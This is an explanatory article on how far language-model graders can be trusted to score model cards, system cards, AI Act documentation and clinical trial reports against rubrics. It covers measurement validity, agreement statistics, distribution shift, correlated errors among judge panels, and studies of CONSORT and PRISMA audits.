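# How far language-model graders can be trusted to audit documentation

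## How a language model scores a document against criteria

A language-model grader is a large language model, together with its prompt and settings, that checks whether a document meets a list of requirements. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge" or "autograder". Each requirement is a criterion, for example "states who ran the evaluation". The criteria and the rules for scoring them make up a rubric, and the grader's decision on one criterion for one document is a verdict. The documents are mostly organisations' accounts of their own work: reports of clinical trials, the technical files that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems, and the model cards and system cards that AI developers publish with their models.

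*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one or two pages. The record has nine sections, covering such things as the model's intended use, the data used to evaluate it and its performance for different groups of people. System cards, which came later, are technical reports on how a developer built, tested and deployed an AI system. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied grading by language models as a cheap substitute for people who compare chatbot answers. They found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers have since applied the method to documents, including large collections of medical trial reports.

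Auditors want language models to score documents because manual reading is expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a manual assessment under the AI Act takes up to two and a half days and costs up to €7,500 for each AI system. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. This comparison overstates the saving, because a legal assessment requires much more than checking whether a topic appears in the documentation. But even a far smaller saving would let an auditor cover every document instead of a sample.

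### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose that a company releases a model called Larch-2, and that its system card contains this invented paragraph about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce in a confident tone:

> Larch-2 gave a false answer on 6% of items in our internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 11% for Larch-1. An outside firm reviewed our method before release.

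An auditor has a rubric with four criteria for this topic. A careful grader would return something like the following.

| Criterion | Verdict | Quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| States who ran the evaluation | Met | "We tested Larch-2" |
| Reports the result as a figure | Met | "a false answer on 6% of items" |
| States the number of test items | Not met | None |
| Identifies any outside reviewer | Not met | None: "an outside firm" has no name |

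Before a grader can score a document, software has to find the relevant passages. System cards are long, and relevant statements turn up far apart. For instance, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions external testing of the model's AI research abilities but doesn't name a tester there. A grader that received only that passage would mark "identifies the outside tester" as not met, even if a later page named the tester.

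One way to find the relevant text is to search for keywords. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) audited what the documentation of 26 code-generating models discloses about ethical sourcing, from licensing to wages. For each technical paper and criterion, their software selected the paragraphs containing matching keywords, added the next paragraph and the section heading, and kept the tables. The grader received shorter documents whole. A keyword search can miss a paper's discussion of a subject if it uses other words, so Xu and colleagues treat their scores for papers as lower bounds. Wording varies widely. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the model documentation they examined, with 97 for usage information alone.

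The score depends as much on which documents the software searches as on which paragraphs it selects. Xu and colleagues gave the model card of OLMo 2, an open model, 0 out of 5 on emissions, but gave its technical report 5. Across all 26 models, the mean score rose from 1.77 to 2.82 when the audit included the documents that the cards refer to. An auditor who reads "not met" therefore needs to know which documents the software searched.

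Next, the grader receives the passage and the criterion in a prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts: an instruction, the criterion, often a definition of it, sometimes worked examples or a reference answer, and the format for the reply. Roucher's tutorial, *Using LLM-as-a-judge for an automated and versatile evaluation*, recommends asking for a written rationale before the rating and using a short scale of whole numbers. For Larch-2, the fourth verdict depends on the definition. The third sentence passes if the card only has to "mention outside review", but fails if a reader must be able to find out which firm did the review.

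Xu and colleagues built this difference into their scale. For every document and criterion, their grader (Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google) answered five yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the source mention the subject at all?
2. Does it add anything beyond asserting that the subject exists or received attention?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could a third party outside the document identify that object, process or party?
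5. Does the source give something verifiable, such as a link or a quotable figure?

The score is the number of consecutive "yes" answers before the first "no". Larch-2's sentence about the outside firm would earn one point for the mention and arguably a second for the timing, but no more, because it doesn't specify a party.

The grader had to give a quotation with every "yes". A program confirmed that all 2,589 quotations appeared in the text the grader had received, which rules out invented evidence but does not show that a quotation supports the answer. Xu and colleagues ran further automatic checks for that, which changed only 6 of 1,447 scores. These checks caught mechanical faults, such as a quotation from inside a bibliography entry, but could not catch a misreading. An auditor can check a "met" verdict by reading one quoted sentence, but must search the document again to check a "not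 met".

The last step is to add up the points for each criterion. With equal weights, the Larch-2 paragraph scores 2 out of 4. Many rubrics weight their criteria according to human judgements of importance. Mamirov and colleagues had three models label each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and took the majority label. They then added up weighted points, in which hallucinations count for 4 out of 100 and the release date for half a point. When a model has several documents, Xu and colleagues keep the highest score that any document earns on a criterion, so a vague or conflicting statement elsewhere does not lower the developer's score.

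### One document alone, or the better of two

The Larch-2 grader used pointwise grading, meaning it scored one document by itself. In pairwise grading, the model sees two texts and picks the better one. Much of the early evidence about LLM judges, including the 80% agreement figure, is about pairs of chatbot answers.

Pairwise comparison is of little use in an audit. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, note that it requires a second response, which many tasks don't supply, and that it gives no finer scale of quality than better or worse. A company's compliance file usually has no counterpart to compare it with. Even if a grader preferred Larch-2's card to a rival's, both cards might omit the number of test items.

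Pointwise grading avoids position bias. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent judgement only 65% of the time. But they warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. If an auditor scores the same company every year, a rise from 2 to 3 could come from a better card or from a new version of the grader.

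### Presence, compliance and truth

Each of the four Larch-2 criteria is about whether a document contains a particular piece of information. This is the easiest kind of question for a grader, because everything needed to answer it is in the text, but the answer can still matter. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives "barely any details" about an internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. These omissions fail a criterion of this kind, and anyone with the card can confirm them.

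To answer a compliance question, a grader must judge whether what the document describes satisfies a rule, which means interpreting the rule as well as reading the text. To test this, Marino and colleagues used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and had legal experts rate from 1 to 5 how probable it was that each system complied with a given article of the AI Act. Lawyers themselves differ on such questions. For one credit-scoring system, the three experts gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A compliance verdict also holds only if the system is as the document describes it. Regulators and internal auditors can check this with source code and transcripts of staff interviews, but the graders in this experiment saw only the supplied text.

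A grader that sees only the document cannot tell whether Larch-2 in fact gave false answers on 6% of items. The sentence reporting that figure would read the same if the real figure were 16%, or if the company had run the test five times and reported the best result. A more capable model would have the same problem, because its input would be identical in each case.

When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong solutions to school maths problems, it accepted them as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, that fell to 3 of 20. A stronger model can also work out the right answer for itself. But nobody can work out Larch-2's error rate on a private benchmark by reasoning alone, so someone has to rerun the test or inspect the records.

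A grader can catch some falsehoods by finding contradictions. If a table in the card gives 8% where the text gives 6%, at least one of the numbers is wrong. With web access, the grader could also compare the card with what the company and others have published. Consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a company can misreport the same figure in every document.

When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators, and suggested third-party audits as one complement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for such audits of today's most capable systems, because public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. They want auditors to have secure access to non-public material,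 and they define four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written at a research centre for AI security and safety, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test frameworks, very large computing budgets or settings that the public service does not offer. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It also found that the card reports declines in safety but gives them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The card would still meet a criterion such as "reports declines in safety".

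For the same reason, Xu and colleagues describe their score as a measure of disclosure. A 5 for fair wages means the documentation contains specific, checkable evidence about wages. Confirming that the company paid fair wages would require checking its records.

### Measuring a grader against experts

To find out how good a grader is, researchers have experts judge the same criteria on the same documents. The experts' decisions are the reference labels. Suppose a grader and an expert each judge 100 criteria:

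| | Expert: met | Expert: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | 85 | 5 |
| **Grader: not met** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of 100. Taking the expert as correct, four further measures follow.

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of criteria truly met that the grader marks as met: 85 of 90, or 94%.
- **Specificity** is the share of criteria truly not met that the grader marks as not met: 5 of 10, or 50%.
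- **Precision** is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right: 85 of 90, or 94%.
- **F1** combines precision and sensitivity as twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is also 94%.

Three of these four look excellent, but the grader passed half of the real omissions, which are usually what an auditor is looking for. How such errors distort a document's total score depends on how many criteria the document actually meets.

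Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. In the example each rater says "met" 90% of the time. If they did so independently of each other, both would say "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of criteria and both "not met" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

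kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Compare a useless grader that answers "met" every time:

| Measure | Grader in the example | Grader that always answers "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 100% |
| Specificity | 50% | 0% |
| Precision | 94% | 90% |
| F1 | 94.4% | 94.7% |
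| Kappa | 0.44 | 0 |

The useless grader ties on agreement and scores higher on F1. Only specificity and kappa clearly show that it is useless. F1 would show this too if it were calculated for the "not met" category, so readers should check which category a published F1 describes.

Kappa can differ widely between two audits with different shares of missing items, even when their graders agree with experts equally often. If the two raters had agreed on 45 "met" and 45 "not met", with the same ten disagreements, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. There is no generally accepted threshold for a good kappa.

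Scores on a scale need other measures. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the grader's score and the expert's. Leniency is the average of the grader's score minus the expert's, so it is positive when the grader scores higher. In the AI Act experiment, Marino and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.46 points above the experts on average, with a mean absolute error of 0.56. The 2025 model o3 averaged 0.19 points below them because its errors ran in both directions and partly cancelled out, but its mean absolute error was larger, at 0.66. Weighted kappa also suits scales, because it penalises a gap of four points more than a gap of one.

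All of these figures use expert judgments as the standard, but experts disagree among themselves. On 80 items that two people labelled independently, Xu and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.87 between the people and 0.80 between the grader and the people. The difference was not statistically significant, although with so few items the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.19. A figure like 0.80 also applies only to the grader, rubric and documents tested. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating an LLM judge as validated because an earlier study got good results with one on a different task.

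## What theory says about when a verdict can be trusted

A grader's record on one set of documents may not carry over to the next. Experiments settle much of the question of when it does, but part of the answer follows from definitions and arithmetic alone.

### What a transparency score measures

"Transparency" has no natural unit. Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with concepts such as democracy, and *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes measurement in four levels, from the concept to the number. The table applies them to an audit of system cards.

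| Level | What it is | In a transparency audit |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Openness to the public, candour about failures, enough detail to repeat a test |
| Systematized concept | The definition a researcher adopts | The card contains specific information about how the developer tested the model |
| Indicator | The procedure that produces scores | The rubric and the grader that applies it |
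| Score | The result for one case | 2 out of 4 for Larch-2 |

Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when its scores capture the systematized concept, and they treat disputes over the background concept separately. A critic who says that a transparent company would also answer journalists' questions is objecting to the definition, while one who says that the rubric omits the number of test items is objecting to the measurement, because the definition requires that kind of detail.

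A comparison with expert labels tests only the last step, from indicator to score. An expert and a grader can agree on every criterion of a rubric that leaves out something important. In Central and South America, for example, some freely elected governments had little power over the military, yet their countries scored high on measures of electoral procedure. Many scholars therefore added to their definition of democracy that an elected government must be able to govern. Catching the problem in the system card that Simula criticised for playing down declines in safety would likewise take a different rubric rather than a better grader.

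Running the grader again does not solve the problem either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to LLM judges, separates random error from systematic error. An auditor can detect random error by repeating the grading and seeing whether the verdicts change. But if a grader always accepts "an outside firm" as an identified reviewer, repeating the grading won't reveal this systematic error because the verdict will stay the same.

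Some reliability statistics from educational testing can also mislead. KR-20, a common statistic for yes-or-no items, is high when documents that meet some criteria tend to meet the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that using one grader with one prompt provides no information about variation between scorers, so the coefficient may reflect the choice of texts and not the quality of the grader. A batch that mixed excellent documents with nearly empty ones could produce a high KR-20 even if the grader made many mistakes.

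*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. A valid judge must change its verdict when a small edit changes the property being judged, and must keep its verdict when an edit leaves that property alone. If Larch-2's card were edited to name the outside firm, the verdict on that criterion should become "met", but if an editor only polished the sentence, the verdict should stay the same. A judge that agrees with human labels won't necessarily meet either requirement. In five public sets of labels, predictors that used only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. The labels were mostly choices between two texts, where random guessing would match roughly half, so surface form explains only part of them, but that is enough for a judge to get credit for agreement that has nothing to do with content.

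Few researchers test for this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed papers that use language models as measuring instruments and found that most checks only compared the scores with another measure of the same concept. For eight measurement tasks in six papers, the researchers reported no validation.

The psychologist Samuel Messick, whom Chehbouni and colleagues follow, held that a valid evaluation must also consider the consequences of using its scores. Suppose a government buys AI systems only from companies with a transparency score above 80%. Companies then have a reason to learn which phrases the grader accepts and add them. Scores would rise without the documentation becoming more informative, even though the grader would still agree with experts on the old documents as often as before. The errors would also increasingly favor companies, because a company that loses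 a contract over a mistaken "not met" will complain, but none will complain about a mistaken "met".

### How a grader's errors distort a score

Sensitivity and specificity together determine what a document's score will be on average. "Met" verdicts come from two sources: criteria that the document meets and the grader recognises, and criteria that it fails but the grader passes by mistake. Adding the two gives the observed rate:

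observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The table shows its average results for documents of different quality.

| True rate | Correct "met" verdicts | Mistaken "met" verdicts | Observed rate | Share of "met" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 19% | 16% | 35% | 54% |
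| 60% | 57% | 8% | 65% | 88% |
| 80% | 76% | 4% | 80% | 95% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Weak documents gain the most. A document that meets 20% of the criteria gains 15 points and one that meets 60% gains 5, so a true difference of 40 points shrinks to 30. For this grader, the formula simplifies to 0.20 + 0.75 × the true rate. Every real difference between documents is therefore multiplied by 0.75, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. If J were zero, the score would carry no information about the document.

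The grader's scores are too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general crossing point as the false-acceptance rate divided by the sum of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, which here is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%.

*When Bayes goes bad* (2026), which studies the same arithmetic in disease testing, notes that the expected measured rate must lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity. With this grader, a card that met no criteria would still score 20% on average. When the true rate is low, most of the error comes from imperfect specificity, so a high published sensitivity offers little reassurance to an auditor who expects poor documentation.

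The last column matters to anyone who acts on single verdicts. The same grader's "met" verdicts are right 88% of the time in the document that meets 60% of the criteria, but only 54% of the time in the one that meets 20%. Its "not met" verdicts are right 91% and 98% of the time, respectively, so an auditor with limited time should recheck the "met" verdicts first in a weak document.

These are averages, and on a rubric of 40 criteria with independent errors, the weaker document's score would typically differ from 35% by about six points. The grader would still rank the documents correctly on average, and an auditor who knows both error rates can estimate the true rate by reversing the calculation. Both conclusions depend on the error rates being the same for every document.

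Suppose instead that the grader's error rates depend on how a company writes. Companies A and B each meet half of the criteria, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Company A reports in short tables, where omissions are easy to see, and the grader's specificity is 0.90. Company B writes long, confident prose that touches on every subject, and specificity falls to 0.70.

- Company A: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 52.5%
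- Company B: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 62.5%

Company B scores ten points higher than Company A even though both meet the same share of the criteria. To match that score, Company A would have to meet about 62% of them. The unearned advantage equals the difference in specificity times the share of criteria that the documents fail, so it grows as documentation gets worse. If both companies met only 10% of the criteria, the advantage would be 18 points.

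Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured differences of this kind in the grading of exam answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers by another, Gemma 3 12B. A second judge showed a similar gap. On mathematics questions, the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Although the study used exam answers rather than system cards, the same mechanism applies, so an auditor who measures error rates on one company's documents cannot assume they hold for another's.

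### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the material researchers validated a grader on and the material an auditor uses it on. The term covers three kinds of change, which have very different consequences.

Sometimes only the share of criteria met changes, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose a regulator validates a grader in an industry where documents meet 60% of the criteria, then uses it in one where they meet 20%. The passages that meet a criterion are of the same kind as before, and so are the passages that fail. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, because each describes only one of these groups. But for the grader in the table above, agreement falls from 89% to 83%, and precision, the share of "met" verdicts that are right, falls from 88% to 54%. An auditor should therefore carry over sensitivity and specificity from an earlier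 study, not agreement or precision.

Lee and colleagues assume this kind of shift when they show that corrections based on sensitivity and specificity remain unbiased where several rival methods fail. They justify the assumption by pointing out that evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. But an unchanged grader's error rates can still change. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a judge's calibration can break when the style of the answers changes, even if the questions are identical.

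A related problem in medicine is called the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare, partly because the severity of patients' disease differs between the two settings. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, the usual definition of sensitivity is incomplete unless it specifies the population.

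The same can happen with documents. Suppose a grader catches 98% of omissions but only 62% of vague statements that fall short of a criterion. If the validation documents fail in these two ways equally often, its specificity on them is 80%. With the same two catch rates, its specificity would be 94% among companies that write very little, if nine in ten of their failures were omissions. It would be 66% among companies with polished but evasive cards, if nine in ten of their failures were vague statements.

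This is a shift in the documents, or covariate shift, in which the texts differ but the right verdict on any given text stays the same. An earlier validation is then partly reusable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that an evaluator can recover a judge's expected error on new material by giving more weight to the old labelled examples that resemble it. In the example, the auditor would give more weight to vague statements. But this works only if the old sample contains every kind of text found in the new material and the auditor knows how the frequencies differ. If the validation set has no tables or no documents in Portuguese, weighting cannot estimate the judge's error on them. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, the method worked on shifts they had constructed but failed between real tasks, and they traced the failure to the word-frequency features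 they had used to estimate the weights.

A change in what a criterion means does the most damage. Suppose that "identifies any outside reviewer" used to require only a mention of outside review, and that a regulator now requires the reviewer's name. Of 100 system cards, 70 met the old criterion and 40 meet the new one. A grader that still applies the old rule perfectly will pass 30 of the 60 cards that now fail, so its specificity drops from 100% to 50% even though neither the grader nor the cards have changed. Reweighting the old labels is useless because they record only whether a card met the old criterion. Experts can reuse the documents but must label them again.

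*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of image models in pathology, illustrates the difference. Eight models learned to classify tissue images from one hospital and were then tested on images from another. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The models' averages ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 when both hospitals used the same definition of a positive case, but the average was about 0.50, the same as guessing, when the definitions differed. The two comparisons used different collections of images, so the change in definition may not explain the whole gap.

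An auditor can often spot new kinds of documents by comparing length, format and vocabulary. The documents and verdicts don't reveal a change of meaning, so the auditor has to compare the rules to find one. A drop in the average score from 65% to 35% could mean that companies are disclosing less or that the grader is missing more of what they disclose.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no general method can resolve this ambiguity without new labels. Their result concerns judges that report probabilities. These should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are correct. Two new collections could have identical texts and judge outputs but different correct answers. A procedure that uses only the old labels and the new texts must assign both collections the same probabilities. For some such pairs, those probabilities will be off by at least 25 percentage points on average in one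 of the collections. To avoid this, an auditor must either assume something about how the correct answers relate to the texts or have experts label some of the new documents. Even a few labels can help. In their experiments, recalibrating with 16 labelled items from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for one common recalibration carried over from the old task.

### Whether a panel of graders is safer

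Auditors can also ask several models and take the majority verdict, as Mamirov and colleagues did with three. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 20% of criteria, independently. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or when all three do (0.2³ = 0.8%), for a total of 10.4%. If they all err on the same criteria, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single grader. The majority can even be wrong more often than a single grader. If errors always come in pairs, so that two wrong graders outvote the third, the majority is wrong 30% of the time.

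Recent measurements are closer to the case of full overlap than to independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles deciding whether a passage supports a criterion. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

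effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

At a correlation of 0.39, adding judges can never make a panel equivalent to more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. Its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

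Some of these "errors" were defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and took the majority of 100 annotators as correct. The panel also beat its average member, which was right on about 67.5% of items, so a vote is still useful to an auditor who doesn't know which grader is best. But adding more judges barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three types of task as Kohli and found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. In smaller panels, replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker, more distinctive ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

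A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the evidence closest to an audit. It compares three inexpensive language models from late 2026 with two classifiers that choose among fixed answers without writing any text. All five applied the same rubrics to essays, chatbot replies and other short texts. Where one classifier was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For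 the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The judges may share a misreading, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric never stated. In either case, agreement among the judges is poor evidence that they match the human raters.

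More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Using models from different developers is the usual remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that limits it. If two graders wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the criteria that a document fails, and r is the correlation between these errors, then both accept the same failure at a rate of:

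p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two graders each accept 20% of incorrect statements, both will accept the same incorrect statement 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 9.8% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving each grader's error rate at a correlation of 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. An auditor therefore gains more from using accurate graders than from using varied ones.

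Gorbett and colleagues' measurements fit this arithmetic. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

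For panels of three or more graders, correlations between pairs aren't enough to predict how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each of three graders is wrong on 20 criteria out of 100, and every pair shares 8 errors. The majority is wrong on 8 criteria if all three graders share the same 8 errors, but on 24 if each pair shares a different 8. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations also cannot determine how often every model fails at once, which limits how accurate any vote can be. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%, more than double the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations implied. The estimate rests on only 17 problems.

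Disagreement between graders is still a useful warning. In the experiments of Gorbett and colleagues, paired models disagreed on about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. Sending disputed verdicts to a person would catch those errors but miss the ones on which both models agreed.

An auditor can find some of the remaining errors without expert labels by giving the graders both each criterion and its negation. If two graders both accept "the card names the reviewer" and "the card does not name the reviewer", they share an error. Using the graders' ordinary outputs, adjusted for their tendency to answer "yes", this check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. But if both graders accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so finding the error requires knowing the right answer.

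## Agreement with experts on medical reporting checklists

Medical researchers have used reporting checklists to assess published papers since the 1990s. Their assessments now serve as expert labels for testing graders, mostly on these checklists:

| Checklist | Documents it covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2010 | Reports of randomised controlled trials | 25 items, or 37 counting sub-items |
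| PRISMA 2020 | Systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question | 27 items, or 42 counting sub-items |
| PRIOR | Overviews, which summarise several systematic reviews | 27 items, or 46 counting sub-items |

One CONSORT criterion is whether the paper explains how the researchers generated the random sequence that assigned patients to groups. Experts and graders both judge this from the paper alone.

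### An audit of 21,041 trials

In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) began with 50 trial reports in which other researchers had already labelled the sentences addressing each CONSORT item. They gave a model the whole article and one criterion at a time. The model returned its reasoning, a verdict of "met" or "not met", and a confidence level.

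| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The audit used GPT-4o-mini because it offered the best balance of speed and accuracy. Its F1 of 0.86 describes only the "met" category, but the other figures show how it handled omissions. All four rows imply that the articles met about 75% of the criteria. Out of 1,000 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would therefore have passed 578 of the 750 that were met and wrongly failed the other 172. Of the 250 that were not met, it would have failed 232 and wrongly passed 18. So 172 of its 404 "not met" verdicts, or 43%, would have been wrong. It would have estimated compliance at about 60%, compared with 75% based on the labels.

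Srinivasan and colleagues then ran the model on 21,041 trial reports published between 1966 and 2024. Average compliance rose from 27% in 1966–1990 to 57% in 2010–2024. Across the whole period it ranged from 35% in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology.

Four of the study's five authors (one clinician and three data scientists) checked 2,210 of these verdicts in 70 articles. They rated 81.2% correct, 10.4% partly correct and 8.4% wrong. The study's discussion cites 91.7% agreement with human experts, which counts every partly correct verdict as agreement. If half of the partly correct verdicts were wrong, the error rate would be about 14% instead of 8%.

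The reviewers also saw each verdict and the model's reasoning before judging whether the verdict was right. People easily accept a plausible answer they are shown, especially a "not met" that they could refute only by searching the whole article. Labelling the articles blind would have avoided this. When two reviewers rated the same ten articles, their kappa was 0.64, so they often disagreed about whether the model was right. The three percentages also combine "met" and "not met" verdicts, so they don't give a sensitivity or a specificity.

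Srinivasan and colleagues used only the model's high-confidence verdicts in the audit. They discarded the 82,195 medium-confidence verdicts, out of 886,788, so the audit has no result for those criteria. The model never reported low confidence. On the labelled articles, high-confidence verdicts had an F1 of 0.95 and were right 92% of the time, while medium-confidence verdicts had an F1 of 0.31. An auditor could instead use the model's stated confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck.

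The filter may also have worked differently in the audit than in the test. In the audit, 91% of verdicts were high-confidence. On the labelled articles, 92% of high-confidence verdicts were correct, so if the high-confidence share had also been 91% there, overall accuracy would have been at least 83%, but it was 81%. Unless the filtered figures also leave out some criteria, the model gave high-confidence verdicts more often on the unlabelled articles.

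The published counts imply about 26 verdicts per article for 1966–1990 and 33 for 2010–2024, so the averages for the two periods may cover different mixes of criteria. Reporting probably improved, since CONSORT didn't exist before 1996, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Only 11 of the 70 checked articles came from the earliest period, too few to tell whether the model made more mistakes on old papers.

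Some results for single criteria are hard to believe. The model counted only 1.6% of the articles as discussing external validity, or whether the findings apply to other patients. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) had methodologists label 150 trials published from 2020 to 2025. The three most commonly failed criteria had failure rates of 87%, 62% and 56%. External validity was not among them, so at least 44% of the trials did not fail it. Recent trials may be better reported, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

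### When errors cancel out

For *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines* (2025), Forero, Abreu and colleagues uploaded 40 papers on acupuncture (20 systematic reviews and 20 overviews) to the free versions of four chatbots in March 2025. Experts in two earlier studies had scored the same papers. Each criterion earned one point if the paper reported it fully and half a point if it reported it partially.

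| Rater | PRISMA score | PRISMA accuracy | PRIOR score | PRIOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 61.2% | | 57.1% | |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.6% | 67.3% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.3% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 89.2% | 60.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% |

On PRISMA, all four models scored the reviews 23 to 30 points too high. The overestimate was larger for poorly reported reviews, as expected from the models' sensitivity and specificity.

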